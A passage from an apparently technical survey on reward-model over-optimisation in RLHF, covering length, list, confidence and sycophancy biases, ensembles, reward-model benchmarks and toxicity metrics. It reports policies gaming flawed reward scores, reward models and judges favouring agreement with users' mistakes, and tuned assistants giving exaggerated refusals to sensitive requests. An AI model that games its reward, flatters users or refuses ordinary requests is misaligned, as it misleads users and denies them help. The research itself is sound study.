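| GoalRM | 56.2% | 89.4% | 55.6% |
| CausalRM | 58.4% | 91.8% | 56.1% |

With the standard reward model, the policy improved on GSM8K but got worse on MATH, so an average of the two results would have hidden the decline. InfoRM did far more harm. Its scores diverged sharply from the policy's accuracy during training, and the policy ended up solving fewer than half as many MATH problems as before. With CausalRM, reward and accuracy moved together throughout. Yang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and better settings might have prevented InfoRM's steep decline. Their accuracy measure is much harder to dispute, since no reward model or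 judge decides whether a final answer is correct.

The share of pairs ranked correctly was a poor guide for choosing among these reward models. On MATH, the standard model ranked the most pairs correctly, yet its policy got worse, while GoalRM ranked the fewest and its policy improved. InfoRM and CausalRM were less than half a point apart in ranking accuracy, but their policies finished 31 points apart. Pairs collected before training can't test a reward model on the answers that the policy learns to write later, and those answers cause the damage.

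## Which features other than quality raise a reward score?

Over-optimisation requires a reward model that overrates some answers. Many of these answers are long, neatly formatted, confident in tone or quick to agree with the user.

### How a feature comes to earn reward

If the chosen answers in the training pairs contain more bulleted lists than the rejected ones, scoring lists higher reduces the reward model's training loss, even if the lists didn't influence the annotators' choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted such features in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A network that could detect only lists would fit these choices best by scoring answers with lists log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, higher. Real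 reward models detect much more, but a list is far easier to detect than a factual error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls such traits "survivor features" because they remain when training compresses many human criteria into one number.

A slight imbalance toward longer answers in the preference data can produce a strong preference for length in the reward model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the trained reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The two scores in most pairs were close. When they were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most of the pairs that the model ranked wrongly.

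Optimisation then enlarges the preference again. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out by how much. Since the best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, a feature found in a share $p$ of the reference model's answers to a prompt will appear in a share $p'$ after tuning, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\tau} \mid \text{feature}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\tau} \mid \text{no feature}]}$$

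Tuning can make a feature common even when annotators only slightly prefer it. Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer answers with the feature, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, and that the reference model uses it in 20% of answers. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and nothing else affects the reward, tuning multiplies the odds of using the feature by $e^2$, or 7.4, and the tuned policy uses it in 65% of answers.

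Reward models inherit some preferences from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten open reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love", and models built on Meta's Llama to words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference also appeared when the team trained both kinds on the same preference data with the same settings. It narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 preference pairs to bring Gemma and Llama close together, and that still did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the result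 means that two teams with the same annotators can end up with different rewards if they start from different language models.

### Length

Length was the first such feature that researchers measured thoroughly. Singhal and colleagues tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of data: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with machine-made preferences (RLCD). Answers got longer in all three. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the team sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after tuning within each bin, where any remaining gain could not be due to length.

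| Training data | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because the answers before and after tuning hardly overlapped in length, so few length bins contained both. With a heavier KL penalty, the overlap was better and the share of the gain not due to length rose to 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of it. Length may appear to matter less on Stack partly because its answers were close to the length limit from the start.

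The last two columns come from a harsher test, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Language models prompted to act as annotators compared the tuned policy's answers with the starting model's. Training with the formula did about as well as training with the learned reward. Any preference for length among these judges can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT, although those answers were longer than the ones from the policy trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

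Those were small models from 2023, and a comparison from December 2025 indicates that a better reward model removes much of the problem. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's account of how it trained a family of reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to tune the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same recipe. With the 7-billion reward model, the reward rose largely because the outputs grew longer, whereas length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion one. The team also tested the policies on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests graded by an LLM judge. For the policy trained with the smallest reward model, the score depended heavily on whether the grading corrected for style, which suggests that much of the score came from length. The largest reward model gave the best style-corrected score and about 3%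 higher accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition than the smallest. The comparison covers only one policy and one recipe, but it agrees with the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that larger reward models are more robust to optimisation.

A reward model can also be biased against length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five open reward models, one older and four near the top of current rankings. They tested the models on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of 171 and a padded correct one of 477. An unbiased model would score each correct answer above the wrong one equally often. The older model, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the short correct answer and much better with the padded one. Several of the newer models scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one less often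 than they did the short correct answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

### Formatting, confident tone and agreement

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested formatting by having a language model rewrite answers into pairs that differed, as far as possible, in only one feature. When that feature was a list, the reward models chose the version with the list 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human readers on only about 15% of these pairs. On pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness, they disagreed with the majority more than half the time. So the reward models mostly learned their preference for lists from people, but their preference for jargon and vague claims largely doesn't reflect human preferences. Across all five features in the study,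 which also included length and flattery, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with a person's.

A confident tone is more harmful because it hides from the user how far to trust an answer. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers and compared them with plainly stated wrong ones. The reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the blunt one above the hedged one more often than not. Tests with *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, found that one model rewarded confidence and another penalised it, but this result is less reliable because it came from only two pairs of answers.

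Fein and colleagues tested reward models for sycophancy, or favoring agreement with the user, on questions the model got right when the user offered no opinion. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. The old DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but one of the newer models reached 58%. Two Skywork models with the same training pipeline had rates of 43% at 0.6 billion parameters and 24% at 8 billion, so size seems to help here, as it does with length bias.

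Shapira and colleagues studied the same question by generating, for each prompt containing a user's mistake, 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scoring them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the selected answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, so an average over all prompts would partly hide these opposite trends. Sycophancy has also been a problem in deployed models, and it led OpenAI to roll back a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

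Annotators may reward agreement with a mistake because they find a supportive answer more pleasant, or because they believe the same thing as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens in many chat products. They have not tested this, but a developer could do so by having other people judge the same pairs of answers.

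### Taking length and style out of the score

The usual remedy is to estimate how much a feature adds to the score and subtract it. For a single reward model, a developer regresses the reward on length over a large set of answers, which gives a slope $g$ in points per word, and then uses

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g \cdot \text{length}(y)$$

Comparisons between whole models work similarly. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers, and the style-controlled ranking of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, both add terms for the difference in style to the formula that predicts who wins:

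$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot (\text{style of A} - \text{style of B})\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's strength and $\gamma$ is the advantage that style gives. AlpacaEval's style term measures only length, while Chatbot Arena's also counts headings, lists and bold text. The corrected result depends only on $\theta$, so it estimates which model would win if both wrote in the same style.

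Correcting for length by regression can remove real quality along with the bias. Suppose that in the data each extra 100 words goes with 0.3 points of real merit, because fuller answers tend to cover more, and with another 0.2 points that the reward model gives for length alone. The regression slope is 0.5, and the correction subtracts all of it, so an answer that needed 100 more words and is truly 0.3 points better gets the same score as the shorter one. The correction is right only if length is unrelated to quality, and for a proof or a set of instructions the two are clearly related.

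Subtracting a feature can also shift the problem to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on every token, at three strengths including zero. Compared with no penalty, the strongest one cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but it also raised the model's stated confidence in its answers from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, from 56% to 41%. MMLU did not change, so a team that measured only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the damage. One likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a model penalized for length drops the hedges first. The experiment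 used one small model, and milder penalties may do less harm.

The slope of reward against length can differ between a whole dataset and the answers to a single prompt, because some prompts call for longer answers than others. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across the pooled answers to AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Within single prompts, however, all four of the newer models ended up penalising length, and in three of them the penalty was stronger than their original preference for or against it. The within-prompt relation is what affects the policy, because best-of-n and most reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt.

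Fein and colleagues got better results by editing the reward model's internal activations. They subtracted the average activations for concise correct answers from the average for padded ones to find the direction that represents length, then removed that component from every answer's activations. This lowered the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval. When the model chose the best of 64 answers to maths problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same technique reduced the penalty on hedging. It failed on sycophancy because edits that lowered agreement with mistaken users also lowered agreement with users who were right.

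### Why an LLM judge is weak confirmation

Teams that doubt their reward score often check it against an LLM judge, but the judge tends to have much the same biases, even though it wasn't trained on the preference data. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for bias towards length, attractive formatting, assertive wording, citations and flattery, which is much the same list as for reward models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models and LLM judges both favour longer answers, and that rich formatting and fake references sway both LLM judges and people.

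Language-model judges can favor flattery more than reward models do. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their rewritten pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all leading models in early 2025. These judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time. People and the study's reward models each chose it about half the time, though often on different pairs. If tuning has made a policy more flattering, such a judge may show a larger improvement than the reward model does.

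Agreement between the two scores is therefore most informative when the better answer has the style that usually scores lower. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects such cases from real votes on Arena, keeping pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A scorer that relies on length and formatting fails on these pairs. A team also needs ordinary pairs, including some where the longer answer is better, because a scorer that always favoured the shorter answer would get all the Arena pairs right.

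## Do separate reward models, ensembles or reward-model benchmarks solve the problem?

A team can check its reward score against a second reward model instead of an LLM judge. The second model takes as little compute to run as the first and returns the same kind of number. This check works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. It is easy to confuse with a weaker check, in which the original reward model scores answers to new prompts.

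### New prompts or a new reward model

Anthropic ran both checks for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In the weaker check, a 52-billion-parameter policy answered prompts it had not trained on, and the reward model used to train it scored the answers. This shows whether the policy's gains carry over to new prompts, but any flaw in the reward model also affects these scores.

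The team learned more from these scores by comparing them with the scores of the answers in the preference data. On prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, the policy's average score was in the upper tail of that distribution, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On ordinary requests for help, it was well inside the distribution. The team concluded that it had over-optimised harmlessness and could still improve helpfulness. The policies' behaviour was consistent with this conclusion. Many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy when they expressed any displeasure.

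For the stronger check, the team compared its two reward models, which were trained on separate halves of the preference data, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores on average than the other, and the gap widened. Larger reward models were more robust, which Gao and colleagues and the Nemotron-Cascade team also found later.

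A gap of this kind shows that some of the gain appears only in one reward model's scores, but not that the answers have become worse. Both scores in Anthropic's test went up during training. Crowdworkers who compared snapshots of later policies also saw improvement, though their ratings did not match the reward models' predictions. The paper warns that the split test is not conclusive, because the two reward models may fail in the same way.

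### Why two reward models make the same mistakes

Anthropic's two reward models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers and started from language models with the same pretraining data. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured how much a shared starting point matters. At each of three sizes, they pretrained Google's T5 language model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each size and task.

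The 25 reward models performed almost identically on ordinary validation pairs. The largest ones ranked 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed much more on the answers selected by best-of-n sampling. When one reward model was used to select the highest-scoring answers, models from other pretraining runs scored those answers much lower than it did. The gap was smaller for models from the same pretraining run. Two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers in a set of 16 more than half the time. Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore think that Anthropic's split test may have understated the problem.

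Comparing a reward model with a second one does not expose the errors they share. Suppose each model's score is the sum of true quality, an error both models share and an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed, with variances of 3, 1 and 1 respectively. If training raises the first model's score by 5, the regression formula for noisy proxies gives an expected rise of 4 in the second model's score and 3 in true quality. The first score overstates the improvement by 2 points, but the two scores' increases differ by only 1 point. If the models shared all their errors, the increases would be identical, however large the errors were.

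A team that wants a second reward model only as a check should therefore choose one with a different base model and, if possible, different annotators. The team can choose freely because the second model doesn't need to be good at training the policy.

### Ensembles

An ensemble brings several reward models into the training itself. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. The simplest takes the mean. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest of the five. Uncertainty weighting takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

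$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y) - c \cdot \mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 2, while one gives answer B a 4 and the other four give it 1.6. B has the higher mean, 2.08 to 2, because of one model's high score. A ranks higher under worst-case scoring, 2 to 1.6, and under uncertainty weighting with $c = 0.5$, 2 to 1.62.

Taking an ensemble's lowest score makes sense only if all the models have the same zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

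Coste et al. followed Gao et al.'s design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxies. They ran every experiment twice, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped at random to imitate how often human annotators disagree. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the ensemble's scores led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but worst-case scoring and uncertainty weighting did not in either condition.

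Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. With PPO and no KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then learned noticeably less. Using an ensemble gave a further benefit beyond those of larger reward models and more data.

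Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results. They used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model, and compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs (pretraining ensembles) with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning (fine-tuning ensembles). In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge, summaries chosen by the pretraining ensemble beat the untuned policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score still fell in many runs with fine-tuning ensembles, and occasionally with pretraining ensembles.

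That judge had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models under test. When the team replaced it with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data, more of the reinforcement-learning runs showed a decline. This is a warning for anyone who uses a second reward model to decide when to stop training, because the related judge still rated answers favorably after PaLM 2's ratings had fallen.

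Some faults persisted with every ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data contained a list, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble of separately pretrained models, about half of the policy's answers contained one. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. A policy tuned for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer opportunities for error. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble scored the change as an improvement. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning when answers resemble the training data, but when answers are very different from it, the models can all err in the same direction, and penalizing disagreement then has no effect.

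The difference in labels probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies. Random label flips don't favour any feature of the answers, so they make individual reward models erratic without giving all five the same bias. Human annotators share some tastes, which every model trained on their choices can learn.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how averaging an ensemble's rewards reduces its members' independent errors but not the bias they share. Its theorem treats the n members as independent draws from one training process, with bounded rewards. As n grows, the true reward of a policy tuned optimally on the ensemble approaches what it would be with the average of infinitely many such members, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Five members thus leave about 45% of the independent error, and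 twenty leave 22%. If the infinite average is biased, the policy converges on the biased answer. The theorem doesn't determine how many members a real run needs, because it also contains a constant that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

Tuning then magnifies the shared error that remains. Suppose every member overrates some kind of answer by 0.5 and the KL penalty has weight $\tau = 0.1$. That kind of answer then becomes $e^5$, or about 150, times as likely as it should be relative to correctly scored answers.

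Few teams can afford to pretrain a model five times to get a varied ensemble. A cheaper option is to build the members on different open model families, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma, Llama and Qwen kept different biases even after identical preference training. Neither ensemble study tried this approach, and it would not remove biases that come from the annotators.

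### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Reward-model benchmarks are meant to identify good reward models by measuring how often each one ranks a known good answer above known bad ones. If they made one good model easy to identify, a team might not need several. The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench (2024), presents pairs of answers. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Most of its prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them.

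Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Part of the drop comes from the format, since a random guess picks the one good answer out of four only 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues also found that results on the two benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself. They suspect some developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark.

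The benchmark predicts the results of best-of-n sampling well. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following, and used each of 113 reward models to select the answer it scored highest. The average quality of the selected answers correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. This makes sense because the benchmark's task, picking one good answer out of four, is a small case of best-of-n sampling.

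In reinforcement learning, however, large differences in benchmark score often had little effect on the resulting policy. The team used PPO to train one 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3, separately with 17 of the reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before this training. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored around 60.3, which is what DPO reached on the same preference data.

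Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse than this. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu line. Both descend from the same Llama base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to hurt results. Results also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished one.

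Their comparison leaves out over-optimisation almost entirely, because they reported only the best checkpoint from several runs for each reward model. Training against two reward models can produce the same peak performance, but with further training performance may hold steady under one and collapse under the other. A team that can't tell when performance has peaked needs to know which kind of reward model it has.

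Benchmark designers also have to decide whose preferences count. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's stated needs with one that ignores them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though slightly lower ones to the answers that ignored the user's needs. On fit to the user, those answers averaged about 1.5 out of 5, while the others averaged almost 4.9. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the answer that met the user's needs in at most 75.94% of cases in any of three subject areas.

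That figure comes from the main test, in which the reward models received only the question and the answers and nothing about the user, so they could beat chance only where the user's needs overlapped with what most people want. Adding the user's history made standard reward models less accurate, since they had never been trained on such input. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than an earlier personalisation benchmark does, but they judged those results by the same personal criteria they had used to build their own benchmark, which favours it.

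### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models write out a comparison of two answers before giving a verdict, so their reasons can be checked as well as their verdicts. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that the reasons matter a great deal. They used two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general conversation, but the average result of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

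A developer would have found no warning in the two models' benchmark accuracy. Lai and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's reasons with reference reasons for the same pair. In one example, the reward model preferred the right reply to someone whose presentation had gone badly, but for its bulleted list rather than its sympathy.

| Benchmark | Correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
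|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns show percentages of the correct verdicts only. During reinforcement learning, the policy can produce lists without the sympathy, and a verdict based on the lists will then be wrong.

Training a reward model on verdicts alone can increase the share of its correct verdicts that rest on wrong reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. They then trained another copy, rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. Its accuracy reached 76.3%, and the share with wrong reasons fell to 29.2%. A policy trained with this copy averaged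 61.7 over eight tests, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the verdict-only copy and 53.9 before tuning.

Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with the final quality of the policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of pairs with both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The difference is striking, but it comes from a handful of reward models, several of which the team had trained to do well on the second measure. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons for most of the data and did the grading, so the measure partly rewards similarity to Gemini's reasoning. In addition, a model's written reasons don't always determine its verdict. The two diverging runs are stronger evidence because they don't depend on Gemini's grading of reasons.

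### When an accurate reward model trains slowly

Accuracy counts only the order in which a reward model places answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between their scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that this distance can matter more than getting the order right. The quantity they study is the reward variance, the spread of scores over the answers that the policy actually tends to give:

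$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Take a prompt with three possible answers. A is good, B is mediocre and C is nonsense.

| Answer | How often the policy gives it | Score from an accurate reward model | Score from an inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| B | 50% | 0.50 | −0.5 |
| C | almost never | −1 | 1 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly, while the inaccurate one ranks only A and B correctly. But the policy almost never gives C, so for now only the pair of A and B affects training. The accurate model scores A and B 0.02 apart and the inaccurate one scores them 1 apart, with reward variances of 0.0001 and 0.25 respectively. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty, the push towards A is proportional to the gap, so the accurate model takes 50 times as long to move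 the policy from B to A. Both models' scores span a range of about 1.5, so a difference in scale doesn't explain the slower training.

If the policy instead gave A and C half the time each, the accurate model would separate the policy's answers by 1.52 and train it quickly, while the inaccurate model would train it to write nonsense. So a reward model can be the better choice for one policy and harmful for another, and a benchmark that leaves out the policy can't distinguish the two cases. Even for the first policy, the inaccurate model is safe only as long as C stays rare.

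Razin and colleagues proved a general version for language models that produce text one token at a time. However accurate the reward model is, the time needed for a given rise in the true reward is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance at the start. Their proofs that training with one reward model can be far slower than with another use the simpler kind of policy from the example. All their proofs assume exact gradients, which real training can only estimate. The pattern held in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and training on a proxy with a higher reward variance sometimes raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

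That last result seems paradoxical, but a follow-up paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain it. In the simple policy, the number that controls an answer's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Suppose that the average is 0.3. A mediocre answer that has a reward of 0.6 and turns up 40% of the time has a rate of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The best answer, which has a reward of 1 but turns up only 1% of the time, has a rate of 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer about 17 times as fast as towards the best one, and the policy can stay on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would help the policy to reach the best one.

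Other mistakes have little effect on training, such as when a reward model gives a bad answer a low but inaccurate score, or misjudges an answer that the policy hardly ever gives. Shang and colleagues used this distinction to build versions of benchmark accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it should harm a particular policy. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some settings.

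A more direct approach is to test candidate reward models on the answers of the model that the team is about to tune. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula for this. If $r$ is the candidate and $r^*$ the true reward, then the gain in true reward from tuning optimally on $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[w\,r^*\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[r^*\big], \qquad w = \frac{e^{r/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]}$$

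The team samples answers from the reference model and scores each one with both the candidate reward and the true reward. They then take an average of the true reward weighted toward answers the candidate scores highly, and subtract the plain average. If the result falls as $\tau$ gets smaller, optimizing harder against the candidate lowers the true reward. The method requires no training. In tests where the same reward model served as both candidate and true reward, fewer than a thousand answers per prompt usually gave a stable estimate, though weak penalties needed more.

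The formula assumes perfect optimisation, but in the same paper PPO and DPO fell well short of the best possible reward for a given KL divergence. It also doesn't account for answers too rare to appear in the sample, and long training runs tend to produce such answers. The larger obstacle is that the team needs a true score, $r^*$, for every sampled answer. Software can supply this score in mathematics, but for advice or conversation people have to read the answers.

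## How does RealToxicityPrompts turn text into a toxicity score?

The toxicity score, long the usual proxy for harmlessness, depends on the sentence openings the model continues, the number of continuations, the classifier that scores them, and how thousands of scores are combined into one figure. Many later papers copied the choices that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues made in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020).

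### From web pages to half-sentences

RealToxicityPrompts takes its sentences from OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team dropped very short, very long and non-English sentences and scored the rest for toxicity with the Perspective API. Only 2.1% of whole documents in the collection score 0.5 or more, so a random sample would have held very little toxic text. The team instead drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and above 0.75. They then cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens on average, became the prompt, and the second half was kept as the human writer's continuation.

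Perspective also scored each half of a sentence separately. Gehman and colleagues call a prompt toxic if it scored at least 0.5, which gives 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. The non-toxic label is a little misleading. Half of the original sentences scored at least 0.5, but the offensive part usually falls in only one half of a sentence. At least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must therefore be openings of sentences that Perspective rated toxic as a whole.

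A harmless prompt can still lead towards an insult. On 1,225 prompts, all five models in the first experiment wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 for toxicity. Many of these prompts were already toxic. The innocuous ones often ended in an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase such as "full of". A model that predicts web text well will sometimes complete such a phrase with a swear word because people complete it that way.

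### Twenty-five continuations, two metrics

For each prompt, the model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. It picks each token at random according to the model's own probabilities, leaving out the unlikeliest tokens, and Perspective scores every continuation. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and $N$ for the number of prompts. The two metrics are

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le 25} s_{ij}$$

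$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\big\{\, i : \max_{j \le 25} s_{ij} \ge 0.5 \,\big\}\Big|$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts whose highest score is at least 0.5. Neither metric uses the scores of the other 24 continuations.

Gehman and colleagues tested models from 2018 to 2020, none of which had gone through preference tuning. They ran CTRL, which takes a code for the kind of text to write, separately with its codes for web text and Wikipedia.

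| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web text | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

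GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in this test, but their toxicity scores were almost the same.

### What "at least once in 25" does to the number

A toxicity probability of 0.48 sounds as if GPT-2 wrote something toxic about half the time. Suppose instead that every prompt carries the same risk $p$ that a single continuation is toxic. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is then

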